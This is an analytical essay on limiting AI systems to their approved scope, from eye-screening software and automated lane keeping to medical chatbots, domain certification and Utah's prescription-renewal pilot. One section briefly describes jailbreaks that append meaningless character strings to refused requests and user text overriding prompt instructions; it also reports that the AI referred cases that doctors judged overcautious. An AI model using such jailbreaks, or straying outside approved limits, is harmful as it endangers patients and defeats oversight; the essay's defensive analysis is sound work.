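A correctly programmed gate can still fail if the data it checks are missing or wrong. Converting a photograph from DICOM to another format can remove the camera model and the patient's details. A wrong entry is worse than a missing one because nothing prompts anyone to check it. If an operator picks the wrong name from the worklist, the gate checks another patient's age and history, finds no problem and attaches the result to the wrong person. Under the label, the user is responsible for matching pictures and file names to patients. Asking each patient for a name and date of birth before the first photograph would catch many of these errors.

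After an application in 2022, the FDA found a newer Topcon camera, the NW500, substantially equivalent to cameras already on sale. That decision lets Topcon sell the camera but doesn't add it to the LumineticsCore label. If a clinic replaces a broken NW400 with an NW500, the gate may therefore block every patient the next morning. The block would be correct, but the clinic would have had no warning, and somebody would be tempted to edit the camera field to get past it.

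A software update is easier to miss because the camera still reports the same model name. The mammography update described earlier shows how much harm such a change can do. A gate can compare the camera's software version with the last one it logged. The label specifies only the camera model, so a new version is a reason to check the results but not to turn patients away.

The list of permitted cameras can also go out of date when an approval widens. Ophthalmology Times' *Eyenuk CEO and founder gives insight into FDA clearance of additional camera* (2023) reports that EyeArt's maker obtained a new FDA clearance to use the NW400 camera. A gate written for the earlier approval would have refused NW400 photographs until someone updated its list.

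Xu and colleagues suggest that a treatment tool could require explicit entries for contraindications. This prevents blank fields but not inaccurate answers, because a busy operator soon learns which answer lets the patient through. If the form asks "Earlier retinopathy diagnosis?" with "No" already selected, the operator may submit it without checking.

An audit of many visits can detect this, although the gate can't detect it in a single visit. Suppose 3% of patients who come for screening have an earlier diagnosis. A clinic could record none in 100 consecutive patients by chance, which would happen about 5% of the time. None in 300 would happen only about once in 10,000 times, so somebody should watch how staff ask the question. Having no default answer also helps, as does asking patients what an eye specialist last told them instead of reading out the condition.

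Warnings lose their effect in a similar way. When few inputs are unfamiliar, most of the warnings from even a fairly good OOD detector are false. Staff who see several a day have good reason to expect the next one to be false, and may start to dismiss them unread. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a technically correct guardrail can fail because its alerts overburden staff, but they have not measured how often this happens. A clinic can at least measure how often and how quickly staff dismiss each warning. If everyone closes a warning within a second, it should be removed or replaced with a block.

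Xu and colleagues would let repeated overrides trigger a restriction or suspension. That could be a mistake if the overrides are justified. Doctors may keep overruling a check for diagnosed diabetes because it can't read records from another clinic. Someone should read the recorded reasons before deciding whether to suspend the service or repair the rule.

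## How far scope checks reduce risk, and what they cost

Even a scope check that blocks every use outside the authorised scope can't prevent the mistakes a model makes within it. The check also turns some patients away, which helps them only if someone then examines them.

### Failures per case presented

Let q be the share of cases outside the authorised scope and d the share of those cases that the scope checks detect and refuse. Let p_in and p_out be the model's failure rates inside and outside the scope. If a refused case never counts as a failure, the failure rate over all cases presented is

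(1 − q) × p_in + q × (1 − d) × p_out.

Suppose 5% of cases are outside the scope, and the model fails on 2% of cases inside it and 30% outside. Without checks, the failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, and the out-of-scope cases produce nearly half of the failures. Checks that detect 90% of out-of-scope cases cut the rate to 2.05%. Detecting the last 10% would cut it by only another 0.15 percentage points. The remaining 1.9% comes from cases inside the scope, so only a better model would reduce it.

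The gain is proportional to q. If 0.5% of cases were outside the scope, the same checks would cut the failure rate from 2.14% to about 2.0%. The formula also assumes that the cases the checks catch are as dangerous as the ones they miss. Checks that catch patients a few months too young but miss patients with treated retinopathy reduce risk less than their detection rate suggests.

Now add the cost of refusing people. Let r be the share of in-scope cases that the gate wrongly refuses, and c the chance that a refused patient never gets a correct answer from anyone else. Counting a missing answer as equal to a wrong one, the total is

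(1 − q) × [(1 − r) × p_in + r × c] + q × [(1 − d) × p_out + d × c].

The same gate can be worth having in one clinic and harmful in another, depending on c. If c were zero, the safest gate would refuse everybody. With c at 20%, the gate above cuts failures only from 3.4% to 2.95%, even if it never refuses an in-scope patient. If it wrongly refuses more than about 2.6% of in-scope patients, it does more harm than good. In a clinic with a specialist nearby, c might be 2%, the same as the model's own failure rate, and wrong refusals would then waste time but not increase failures.

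### A stop sign in Germany

To use this formula, a manufacturer needs a value for d, and some checks allow a much better estimate than others. Kläs and colleagues use the example of software that recognises stop signs to explain why. Its authorised scope, which they call the target application scope, is public streets in Germany. They set a target of at most a 0.2% chance that the software misses a stop sign without giving a warning. To show with 99.99% confidence that it meets this target inside the scope, a developer testing it on 100,000 stop-sign images has to find fewer than 149 misses.

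Kläs and colleagues count every output outside the scope as a failure, so p_out is 1. They suppose that 0.05% of uses are out of scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or Germany has redesigned its signs. Those uses account for a quarter of the 0.2% limit, so testing has to show a failure rate of 0.15% or less.

A satellite position check wins some of that back. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope uses happen abroad and that the check detects 99% of these, which gives d = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. On its own, this would raise the permitted failure rate from 0.15% to about 0.175%. (Their published figures are higher because they also include a monitor that catches 30% of the software's misses.)

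The 99% is assumed for the example, but a manufacturer could estimate the real figure. Everyone agrees where the border is, so engineers can drive cars across it, or replay recorded journeys, and count how often the check puts the car in the wrong country.

Developers can't make such a count for a learned detector that judges whether an image looks unfamiliar. They can measure its false alarms on a representative sample of images from inside the scope, but nobody has a representative sample of everything outside it. A detection rate measured on French signs wouldn't apply to a German sign that nobody has designed yet. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence, but consider it questionable to include any benefit from them in the calculation.

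That is a sound rule for unforeseen inputs. For a foreseeable mistake, such as a picture of the wrong organ, a developer can measure a detection rate, but it applies only to the part of q that comes from that mistake. In general,

d = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …,

where s₁ is the share of out-of-scope uses that come from one cause and d₁ is the detection rate for that cause. Suppose that 20% of an eye clinic's out-of-scope uses involve the wrong camera, 10% involve patients who are too young, and 70% involve patients with an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. If the checks detect 99%, 99% and 40% of these, d is about 58%. Perfecting the camera and age checks would add 0.3 percentage points. Raising detection of earlier diagnoses to 60% would add 14.

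The share q is harder to estimate than the position of a border. Kläs and colleagues think that statistics alone will rarely provide it, so developers have to add pessimistic expert estimates. In their approach, q also grows with time, because streets and signs change after the approval. A clinic could estimate its own q by comparing each visit in a random sample with the patient's full history, including records held elsewhere.

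Setting p_out to 1 is cautious when deciding whether to approve a product, but it overstates the gate's benefit. In the clinic with q at 5%, it would raise the estimated failure rate without checks from 3.4% to 6.9%, and the same gate would appear to prevent more than three times as many failures. Someone deciding whether a gate prevents enough failures to justify its refusals should use a realistic p_out.

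### Refusals in eye clinics

In the LumineticsCore trial, 38 of 857 results (4.4%) were "insufficient quality", meaning the device refused to assess the patient. Ten of those patients had the disease. If none of the ten had followed up on their referral, the device would have led to a diagnosis for 173 of the 208 people with the disease (83%), below its published sensitivity of 87.4%.

Routine clinics can't always match the conditions of a trial, as an early study of Google's eye-screening system in Thailand found. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health. The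 research identified several social and environmental factors that affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. An estimate of r or c from a well-equipped clinic may therefore not hold in another.

The fallback varied too. Before the software arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in their ability to read the photographs. If a clinic responded to a refusal by relying on the nurse's reading alone, its value of c would depend on who was working that day.

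A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system referred 2,412 of them (31.5%) because of diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so that figure is only an upper limit on the share of ungradable images. In the LumineticsCore trial, 32% of participants had either a positive result or a refusal, and one in seven of these were refusals. Two services could refer the same share of patients but have very different refusal rates, so a health service planning for refusals has to count them separately.

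Regional retina specialists checked every image in the Thai study as a safety measure. This should keep c low, but it uses the special ​ists' time that screening software is supposed to save. Sending them only the refused images and a random sample of the rest would take less of their time.

Refusals can also fall mainly on certain patients. Cataracts cloud the photograph and become more common with age. Suppose a device refuses 2% of patients under 65 and 12% of those over 65, and the older group makes up a fifth of all patients. The device would refuse 4% of patients overall, and 60% of those refused would be over 65. If one in five refused patients never gets an answer elsewhere, 2.4% of older patients would go without one, compared with 0.4% of younger patients.

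Checks on records can affect some patients more than others for reasons unrelated to their eyes. People who have recently moved, or whose history is in another clinic's system, are more likely to have blank fields and so to face extra questions or a referral. An overall refusal rate would hide both patterns, so clinics should break refusals down by age and other groups, and by the rule that caused them.

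### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which an automated driving feature is designed to operate, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines it. A permit or approval can then restrict a vehicle to a particular area, speed or type of weather.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft international rules, lists what the manufacturer has to describe, including geographic limits, types and condition of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A draft approval form from the European Commission (2021) also required figures, such as the minimum visibility in fog, the heaviest rainfall and the highest wind speed in which the vehicle may operate.

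Figures like these make a limit much easier to enforce, because a vehicle can compare measured rainfall with a maximum without anyone having to judge whether the rain is "heavy". The LumineticsCore label gives a minimum age and names the camera, but it sets no threshold for "blurred vision".

### Ten seconds to hand over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns an operational design domain (ODD) into conditions that the vehicle must check. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the first version, which was limited to 60 km/h, as mainly a traffic jam assistant. The current limit is 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safe place to stop.

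The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if seven conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No fault affects the system's safe operation.
- The recorder that logs exchanges between driver and system is working.
- The weather, surroundings and road allow the system to operate.
- The system has passed its self-check.
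- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between opposing directions.

This is a gate that keeps checking after it has let a case through. If a condition stops holding during the journey, the vehicle generally has to demand at once that the driver take over. The regulation fixes the timing:

| Time since the demand | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning with a sound or vibration, and suspends films or other entertainment on its displays |
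| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning more insistent and adds vibration if it is moving |
| From 10 seconds | If the driver hasn't responded, begins a controlled stop with its hazard lights on |
| After stopping | Keeps the system off until the driver restarts the engine |

When the vehicle knows in advance that it will leave its permitted conditions, for instance at a motorway exit, it has to issue a takeover request early enough to stop before then without the driver's help. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared. It therefore has to issue the request more than half a kilometre before the exit.

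Fog and roadworks may appear without warning, so the vehicle has to demand that the driver take over as soon as it detects them. It may then have to drive for ten seconds or more in conditions outside its approval, though it can slow down. Software that reads retinal photographs can refuse immediately, because it isn't controlling a vehicle that may be travelling at 130 km/h.

The vehicle also has to lower its maximum speed when its sensors or the weather require it, so its authorised scope narrows as visibility worsens. LumineticsCore has no equivalent, because its label doesn't change with the quality of the evidence about a patient.

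Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through an audit, track tests and road tests, but the tests can cover only situations that somebody has thought of. The distinction drawn by Kläs and colleagues applies here too. Engineers can measure how often a vehicle mistakes an ordinary road for a motorway, but it is much harder to show that its sensors will recognise every kind of bad visibility.

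### A wider regulation, not yet in force

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The new rules, which don't cover driver assistance, will require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance continuously and store safety data.

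The draft regulation reported as "adopted" has not yet completed the legal process. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object, which means at least 13 of the 62 AFP counts. Those who voted in June were unanimous, so it will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Countries in this agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate agreement that will contain the same rules without that recognition.

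A proposed edit to the accompanying guidance, recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording is more accurate because fog can put a car outside its ODD without anyone having broken a rule.

### Autopilot away from the motorway

Tesla's Autopilot relies mainly on the driver to keep it within its limits. It combines automatic steering (Autosteer) with cruise control that responds to traffic. It is driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible at all times. Under United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers systems of this kind, they need not recognise every environmental condition, and drivers are expected always to be in control.

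US safety investigators asked for Autopilot to be limited to suitable roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle recalls, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

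Tesla's remedy was a software update. It promised more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers engage Autosteer or use it outside controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, according to the recall notice quoted by Teslarati. The extra checks imply that at least some of the cars can detect when they are off these highways. Tesla therefore seems to have had the information to block Autosteer there, but chose to supervise drivers more closely instead.

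Tesla's choice is defensible because an attentive driver can correct the system's mistakes, which lowers p_out, and a block would remove any benefit the feature has on ordinary roads. But this defence is weakest when the driver has stopped paying attention, the misuse the recall was meant to address. Judging the choice from thirteen crashes would also require figures for how far people drove with Autopilot on each kind of road and how often they crashed there without it.

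NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked, including whether it addressed the use of Autopilot in environments it wasn't designed for. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. With so many cars on the road, that number alone is weak evidence of whether the update reduced the risk. NHTSA's own tests with the camera obscured are better evidence, and they found no difference before and after the update in when the driver warnings began.

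By 28 January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The inquiry is about whether the update was adequate, which this figure doesn't measure. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a closing notice, so the inquiry was probably still open in October 2026.

A separate investigation concerns Tesla's more advanced assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA was examining nine crashes in fog, glare or other poor conditions. The cameras were not detecting hazards, and the software failed to alert drivers quickly. Tesla has told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

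The two investigations involve very different scope checks. A car can find out what kind of road it is on by comparing its position with a map, even when its cameras see badly. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone to spot hazards, so fog impairs the same cameras that should detect the problem. A second type of sensor could help, provided the same weather doesn't affect both.

### Why a road is easier to check than a patient

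A car's manufacturer supplies the sensors, software and brakes together, so it can measure whether the car is within a limit and act on the result without anyone having to enter information. The maker of an eye-screening product receives only the photographs and whatever records the clinic sends with them, and has no control over how a clinician uses the result.

Driving mistakes also become apparent sooner. A collision is obvious within seconds, and Regulation 157 requires a recorder that helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A patient whose retinopathy was missed may notice nothing for years, and by then nobody may remember which camera took the photograph or what the patient said about earlier diagnoses.

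Regulation 157's greatest advantage may be that all seven of its conditions concern the present state of the car, the driver or the road. Several are hard to measure, but all leave some evidence that a sensor could detect at the time. By contrast, a diagnosis of retinopathy made years ago may leave no evidence in the photograph or the clinic's records.

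## Keeping generative systems within an approved task

Unlike LumineticsCore, which takes in photographs and returns one of three results, a generative system takes in any text, and often any image, and composes a new answer each time. Most such systems run on a large language model (LLM), which writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. A company that makes a medical chatbot usually rents a general-purpose LLM, called a foundation model, from a supplier and adds its own instructions and software. An approval could limit the chatbot to one task, such as explaining the medicines a patient already takes, but checking that it stays within that task is much harder than it is for LumineticsCore.

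The OOD scores described earlier compare an input with reference data. Suppliers often don't disclose the text they use to train foundation models, so the chatbot's maker may have nothing to compare with. Even having the data wouldn't help much, because the public web contains questions about tax, poetry and children's drug doses, so a request far outside the approved task may look ordinary. Most out-of-scope requests to a chatbot are familiar to the model but outside the label, which in eye screening was true only of exceptions such as the patient with an earlier retinopathy diagnosis.

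A conversation can also drift gradually from information to treatment advice. A patient might ask what a statin does, then which side effects are common, then mention sore legs, and finally ask whether a week without the tablets would show if they are the cause. Small risks add up over many answers. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of straying outside the task, 18% of 20-answer conversations would contain at least one that did.

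A supplier can update a foundation model after a regulator has assessed a product built on it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of FDA ideas, notes that the foundation model may influence what a product refuses to answer, while the product's maker may have little information about the model. An update could therefore loosen a medical product's limits without its maker changing anything.

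### Prompts, classifiers, permissions and refusals

Developers have four common ways to limit a generative system:

| Method | What it limits | How it fails | After the supplier updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | What the model tends to write | A user's text can override them | The new version may follow them less closely |
| Training the model to refuse other tasks | What the model tends to write | Some wordings get round the training, and the model may refuse proper requests | The developer may have to repeat the training |
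| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Which messages get through | They miss unexpected wordings, or a drift across several messages | They still run, but their error rates may change |
| Fixed tool permissions | What the system can do | They don't limit what it writes | They still hold |

The first two depend on the model's own behaviour, and people have become good at defeating them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) cites many successful attacks. In one kind, the user adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The same string can work with many requests, so users can share it.

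Tool permissions are the firmest limit because ordinary code enforces them. If the program that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy accepts only drugs on a fixed list, no wording can make it send another. Aletheia applies the same idea to requests, with refusals written in code. The FDA has cleared at least one product with a fixed core, which is made by a company called UpDoc and was cleared in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician.

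A chatbot that can't send a prescription can still tell a patient to double the dose of tablets they have at home, so the developer also needs classifiers that check the chatbot's text. If the model answers 2% of off-task requests and a classifier misses 20% of those answers, 0.4% of off-task requests still get an answer on average. Combining the methods protects less than this average suggests, because an attacker who finds a wording that defeats both can use it every time.

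### Off-label advice from a shopping assistant

Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, built an early classifier to detect when a model's output oversteps by recommending a medicine for a condition the FDA hasn't approved it to treat. He imagined a shopper who photographs a product label and asks a question about it. His program finds the names of medicines and diseases in the exchange and looks up the medicines' approved uses in an FDA database. If the answer mentions a disease outside those uses, a second language model judges whether the answer recommends the product for that disease.

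He tested the program on answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose model released in 2024. He chose 35 medicines with 143 known off-label uses and put each use into 100 question templates, which made 14,300 questions. The program flagged 15.4% of the answers. In a random sample of 2,000 answers that people had checked, 86% of its flags were correct and it caught 80% of the off-label recommendations.

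If that sample is representative, about 2,350 answers recommended an off-label use, and the program missed about 460 of them. Used as a filter, it would have reduced the proportion of off-label recommendations among the answers reaching the shopper from 16% to 4%, but also blocked about 310 acceptable answers. Its flags would be less reliable in ordinary use, because he had written every question around a known off-label use. If only 1% of answers recommended an off-label use, the same error rates would make three quarters of the flags false alarms.

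The program also checks only the disease, so it doesn't detect a recommendation at the wrong dose, for a patient of the wrong age, or for a patient with a condition that makes the medicine dangerous. Lopez-Martinez lists all of these as gaps. The filter suits a shopping assistant better than a hospital, where it might block too much, since he notes that up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label.

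### Domain certification

Filters like this one come with measured error rates, which an attacker can make irrelevant by finding the wordings they miss. Emde and colleagues wanted a limit that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a second, "guide" model G, which the developer trains only on text from the approved task. The LLM, L, reads the user's prompt x and drafts an answer y of N tokens. VALID accepts the draft only if

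log₂ (L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N,

where L(y|x) is the probability that the LLM gives this exact answer after this prompt, G(y) is the probability that the guide model gives the answer without seeing the prompt, and k is a limit the developer chooses. If the draft fails, the LLM tries again, up to T times, and then the system abstains.

An answer can pass only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the LLM has at most T chances to produce it. The probability that the whole system M gives the answer y is therefore bounded for every prompt:

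M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

Emde and colleagues use an example in which the LLM assigns every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide model assigns 0.05 to each token of an on-topic sentence and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The LLM's probability per token is therefore 2 times the guide's for the on-topic sentence and 10 times for the off-topic one. Setting k = 2 allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so the on-topic sentence passes and the off-topic one is rejected. With T = 1, the bound for an off-topic sentence of 20 tokens is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, for any prompt. An attacker might find a prompt that makes the LLM almost certain to write the sentence, but that would raise the ratio and make rejection more certain.

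The right-hand side of the bound doesn't depend on the LLM, L, so a supplier's update can't weaken the guarantee, though it can change how many good answers the system rejects. However, the developer needs the LLM's true token probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

The guarantee covers one exact answer at a time, so it does not ensure that the system will stay on topic. Emde and colleagues accept that off-topic answers can be worded in too many ways to list, so they certify the system against a finite collection of them and take the worst bound among them. In their example, a service that handles ten requests a second can tolerate one answer from that collection a year, and they suggest a limit of about one in a billion. That limit is low enough for a single answer, but with 1,000 answers in the collection, each at the limit, the bound would allow about 300 a year.

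The method also depends on the guide model giving low probabilities to text outside the task. Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical question answering, and report tight bounds with little extra refusal. In medicine, however, telling medical text from other text is easier than judging whether advice is safe for a particular patient. "Take two tablets a day" is ordinary medical language whether or not the patient has kidney disease, and the guide model isn't given the prompt that mentions the kidneys. If a patient asks whether to double a dose, the most dangerous answer may be "Yes", a single token to which any guide model trained on medical conversations would give a high probability. Domain certification could keep a health chatbot from helping with tax fraud, but it wouldn't keep the chatbot from giving treatment advice instead of information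 unless the two are worded differently.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative products. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the agency's page, it does not propose policy changes, set expectations for evidence, or settle whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

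The paper places each function of a product on two axes. One is the function's activity, which has four levels: giving information without directing the user, directing the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports these examples:

| Activity | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
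|---|---|---|
| Directing the user | Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acting alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A function's position on the activity axis can change during a conversation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a tool may begin with general information and become more directive, and that patients may be less able than professionals to tell whether an answer is reliable. Innolitics adds that the FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so advice that ends with "talk to your doctor" would still count as advice. Relying on a narrow label is therefore risky for a manufacturer. If its "information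 only" chatbot regularly tells patients what to do, the FDA could reasonably treat the product as one that directs treatment, since American law lets the agency infer intended use from a product's design.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment before sale, inspired by how doctors qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. It would avoid the impossible task of testing a chatbot on every possible message. The manufacturer would first run the finished product, not just the foundation model, through benchmarks covering up to ten abilities, including keeping to scope. Testers would check this with adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift, and would also count refusing too many proper requests as a failure.

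The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from a test on old patient records, to a "shadow" trial in which nobody acts on the output, to a prospective study. A good benchmark score for scope would be useful evidence about a product's limits, but it wouldn't enforce them. It would measure how often the product fails on the testers' prompts, which will differ from the ones users write.

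After sale, the options are to repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and monitor for drift. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could file a *device master file* for a foundation model. The FDA keeps this file confidential, and device manufacturers can cite it in their own applications with the supplier's permission. Innolitics reports that the file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary and, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The commitment to give notice may be the most valuable part, because it would let manufacturers test a new version before the model changes. However, a supplier with many other customers may see little reason to make that commitment.

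### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026, and firms that advise manufacturers have published their views. They disagree most about whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that builds medical AI products and prepares FDA applications, strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a study done before sale covers one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. It has also proposed rerunning tests every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice.

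Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. She writes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to go through with it, and that the new controls after sale may need new legal powers. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set the requirements that would determine its pass marks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies other gaps, such as which generative functions count as devices at all and how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

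Nightly tests could work well for detecting sudden changes caused by updates. Suppose a chatbot answers 1% of out-of-scope questions instead of declining them, and its manufacturer draws 300 such questions each night and raises an alarm if the chatbot answers eight or more. A false alarm would occur about once every three months. If an update raised the rate to 3%, the test would have about a two-in-three chance of catching it on the first night. But the manufacturer chooses the test questions, and if patients start to use the chatbot for something those questions don't cover, the nightly score will stay the same, so somebody also has to read real conversations.

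The case for the exchange is weakest where harm is slow to appear or hard to trace. A patient who stops a statin on a chatbot's advice may have a heart attack years later, and no monitoring system will connect the two. For products like that, I expect evidence gathered before sale to remain the main safeguard.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah already lets Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, use a generative system for one narrow medical task, renewing prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreed task. The agreement isn't an approval in the FDA's sense, and the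 state expressly declines to endorse the product.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment or change one. Several of the limits are easy to check, and one isn't:

| Limit | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The right patient | An outside identity service, and the name on the medicine's label | Little, if the service works |
| A drug on the agreed list | Comparison with the list | A drug that shouldn't be on the list |
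| An existing prescription, at the same dose | A photograph of the label or bottle, then national dispensing records | A doctor has since stopped the drug |
| The drug still suits the patient | Questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests | Anything the patient doesn't know or mention |

The dispensing records come from Surescripts, a network that connects pharmacies and prescribers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that these records can show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped it, and that they lack blood test results and doctors' notes. It also acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's sole focus. This is the same problem as the unrecorded retinopathy diagnosis, but here the outcome is a prescription.

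The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to the patient's full medical record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so this requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline. It justifies this approach partly by noting that pharmacists in most states can already issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

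That defence depends on the list of drugs. The memorandum describes the list of about 190 entries as excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, for which the office now proposes a blood test and a doctor's visit. The office also proposed adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the software could have renewed while following the original list perfectly. The office proposed these changes months after launch, following criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

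### 250 patients, then 1,000

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, but the signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total.) The system would move from acting under supervision to acting alone on the FDA's activity axis once it had served 250 people. Even if doctors found no serious errors among those patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%.

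Throughout the pilot, the system has to pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports with the number of requests accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the agreement becomes void if Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate corrective plan. But the agreement doesn't set pass marks for the measures it names for each phase, so no particular rate of disagreement would stop the pilot or keep it from moving to the next phase. The FDA asks for pass marks in advance even when a manufacturer only plans to update a device.

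The state has published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered this overcautious in 31% of those cases. In about 65 of every 1,000 requests, therefore, the system would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information first. A 5% to 10% sample in the third phase would include only three to six of those 65.

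A request for more information doesn't mean that a renewal would have caused harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, mentions no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements up to then as moderate risk at most. An outside team found weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, though the office considers harm to typical users unlikely and says hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. A more basic weakness of the agreement rate is that doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the doctor and the system could agree and both be wrong. Following up patients, or comparing a sample of cases with the patients' full records, would be a better test.

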